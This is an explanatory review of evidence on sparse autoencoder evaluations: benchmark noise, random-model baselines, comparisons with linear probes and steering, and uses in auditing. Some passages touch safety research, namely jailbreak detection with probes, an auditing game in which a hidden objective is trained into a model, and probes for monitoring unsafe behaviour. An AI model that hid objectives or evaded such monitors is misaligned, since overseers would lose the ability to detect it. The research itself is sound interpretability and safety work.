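In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined these tests and automated interpretation, in which one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict the latent's activations. Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed. He also trained 35 autoencoders on the *SynthSAEBench* data and checked whether the scores agreed with how closely the latents' writing directions matched the true features.

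| Test | Spread between repeated runs | Rank correlation with the true match |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 1.2% | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 6.2% | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 2.8% | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.5% | needs real text |
| RAVEL, separation of facts | 0.2% | needs a real model |

The negative correlation means that better autoencoders got lower SCR scores. Even with 10 latents removed, a perfect dictionary made from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP scores fell as autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B were trained further, although TPP looks acceptable in the table. TPP also correlated with quality at 0.71 when the test used features the dictionaries were too small to contain. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

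Sparse probing did better, especially a newer version that used 113 datasets instead of 5 and whose scores varied by only 0.2% between runs. It still did not reliably separate good autoencoders from very good ones. On the artificial data, nearly all the autoencoders reached over 99% accuracy with 16 latents on single features they should have learned, although their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

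Small improvements are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, three times each. The differences between variants exceeded the random variation between runs on only 7 of 34 measures, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error is by far the most precise measure, which helps explain why researchers still report it even though it isn't the one they care about most.

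### Do the scores reflect what the model has learned?

A good score might also come from the text a model reads rather than anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tests this on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, autoencoders trained on these models had reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those for trained models.

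This is probably because a random network still passes along information about its input. If each word produces a characteristic activation, an autoencoder can learn a latent for "Tuesday" that is sparse and easy to explain, even though the network has learned nothing about days. High average scores are therefore poor evidence that latents represent concepts the model has learned. Latents from trained models may still be meaningful, since two sets of latents can be equally easy to explain and represent very different things.

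Random baselines also cast doubt on other tests. According to Chanin, the random baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* matched trained autoencoders on automated interpretation, sparse probing and causal editing, which changes a model's output through the autoencoder's latents.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

A practical test of a dictionary is whether it does a job better than methods that don't need one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers that use latents with logistic regression on the activations. They chose conditions in which sparse, meaningful inputs ought to help, such as few training examples, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. The latent-based classifiers did worse on average in each condition. They did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of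 other methods did not consistently improve the best result.

In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same team recalls that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative to compare them with. They also suspect that reconstruction error is a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested classifiers on a task closer to AI safety, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Some of the requests contained jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The team trained the classifiers on one set of jailbreaks and tested them on new ones. A classifier that used only a few latents did worse than a linear probe, which uses a single direction in the activations. The team had expected the classifier with few latents to generalize better because it would have less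 opportunity to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

The team offered two possible explanations. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the linear probe combines many concepts and the dictionary is working as intended. Or the model may have such a concept, but the autoencoder failed to learn it. Either way, a developer who wants to detect harmful requests would do better with the linear probe, which also takes much less compute.

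Steering results support the same conclusion. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. Chanin reports that steering with latents did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than steering with a difference in means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

### Is classification a fair test?

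Sam Marks, who helped develop the method behind SCR, disputed what DeepMind's result implies about dictionaries. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalize better. The experiment mainly tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, and they might not, however good the latents are.

Marks sees more promise in cases where labelled data cannot separate the right concept from a misleading one. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and everyone in another profession is a woman. A classifier could then predict profession from gender, and no training example would reveal the mistake. A person who can read explanations of the latents can remove the latents about gender without collecting new labels. A linear probe for gender would need labelled examples in which gender and profession vary separately.

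The argument is sound in principle, but its best-known demonstration has become less convincing because deleting gendered words from the text also worked well on the task Marks had used. He accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but still expects the approach to matter in harder cases. A participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would come up often, since a developer could collect better data with the effort that interpretability would take.

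A member of DeepMind's team replied that the classification result was one of several reasons for their pessimism. Attempts at other tasks had failed too, problems such as absorption had accumulated, and the successes seemed narrow. He thought that if dictionaries were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find good uses for them.

### Where dictionaries have helped

The most promising uses involve finding things researchers did not know to look for. Training a linear probe requires labelled examples of a known concept, but researchers can use a dictionary to find candidate concepts without any labels. In DeepMind's experiment, the latents that the classifiers used quickly revealed accidental patterns in the training data, which the team then removed. Removing them may have made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the linear probe also benefited from the cleaner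 data.

Kantamneni and colleagues list other successes. Smith and Brinkmann used latents to find undesirable features in a preference model, which scores a language model's answers during training. Such features can help explain why the language model misbehaves after training. Karvonen and colleagues removed latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. This worked better than the alternatives when labelled examples were scarce. But each of these results comes from a single case study, and the comparisons vary in rigor.

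Autoencoders may also be useful for auditing. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a hidden objective into a model and others try to discover it. Marks and his colleagues ran such a game, and autoencoders initially seemed to be one of the best tools. They later found that semantic search, which looks for training texts with a related meaning, was a good alternative. The autoencoder's discoveries are still real, but this weakens the case for training an expensive one when the auditor can search the training data.

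### What developers use now

After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, at least in the short term. Smith and colleagues no longer expected that a little more work would make models easy to understand, but they did not rule out using sparse autoencoders for auditing or generating hypotheses. Members of the team released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries later in 2025.

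The team recommended linear probes as a low-compute way to detect unsafe behavior in frontier models. A probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, whereas a wide dictionary adds a large matrix multiplication to every token. Methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs are another alternative. One participant in the discussion with Marks noted that these often explain behavior well enough today, though they may not always.

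Other developers have also continued to work on dictionaries or related methods, including Alibaba with its Qwen suites and Anthropic with its cross-layer transcoders. The same participant liked Anthropic's work partly because Anthropic accepts that researchers may have to adjust the latents by hand, rather than treating them as the model's true features. These projects show that developers still consider learned dictionaries worth training, but publishing one for outside researchers doesn't mean relying on it to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release.
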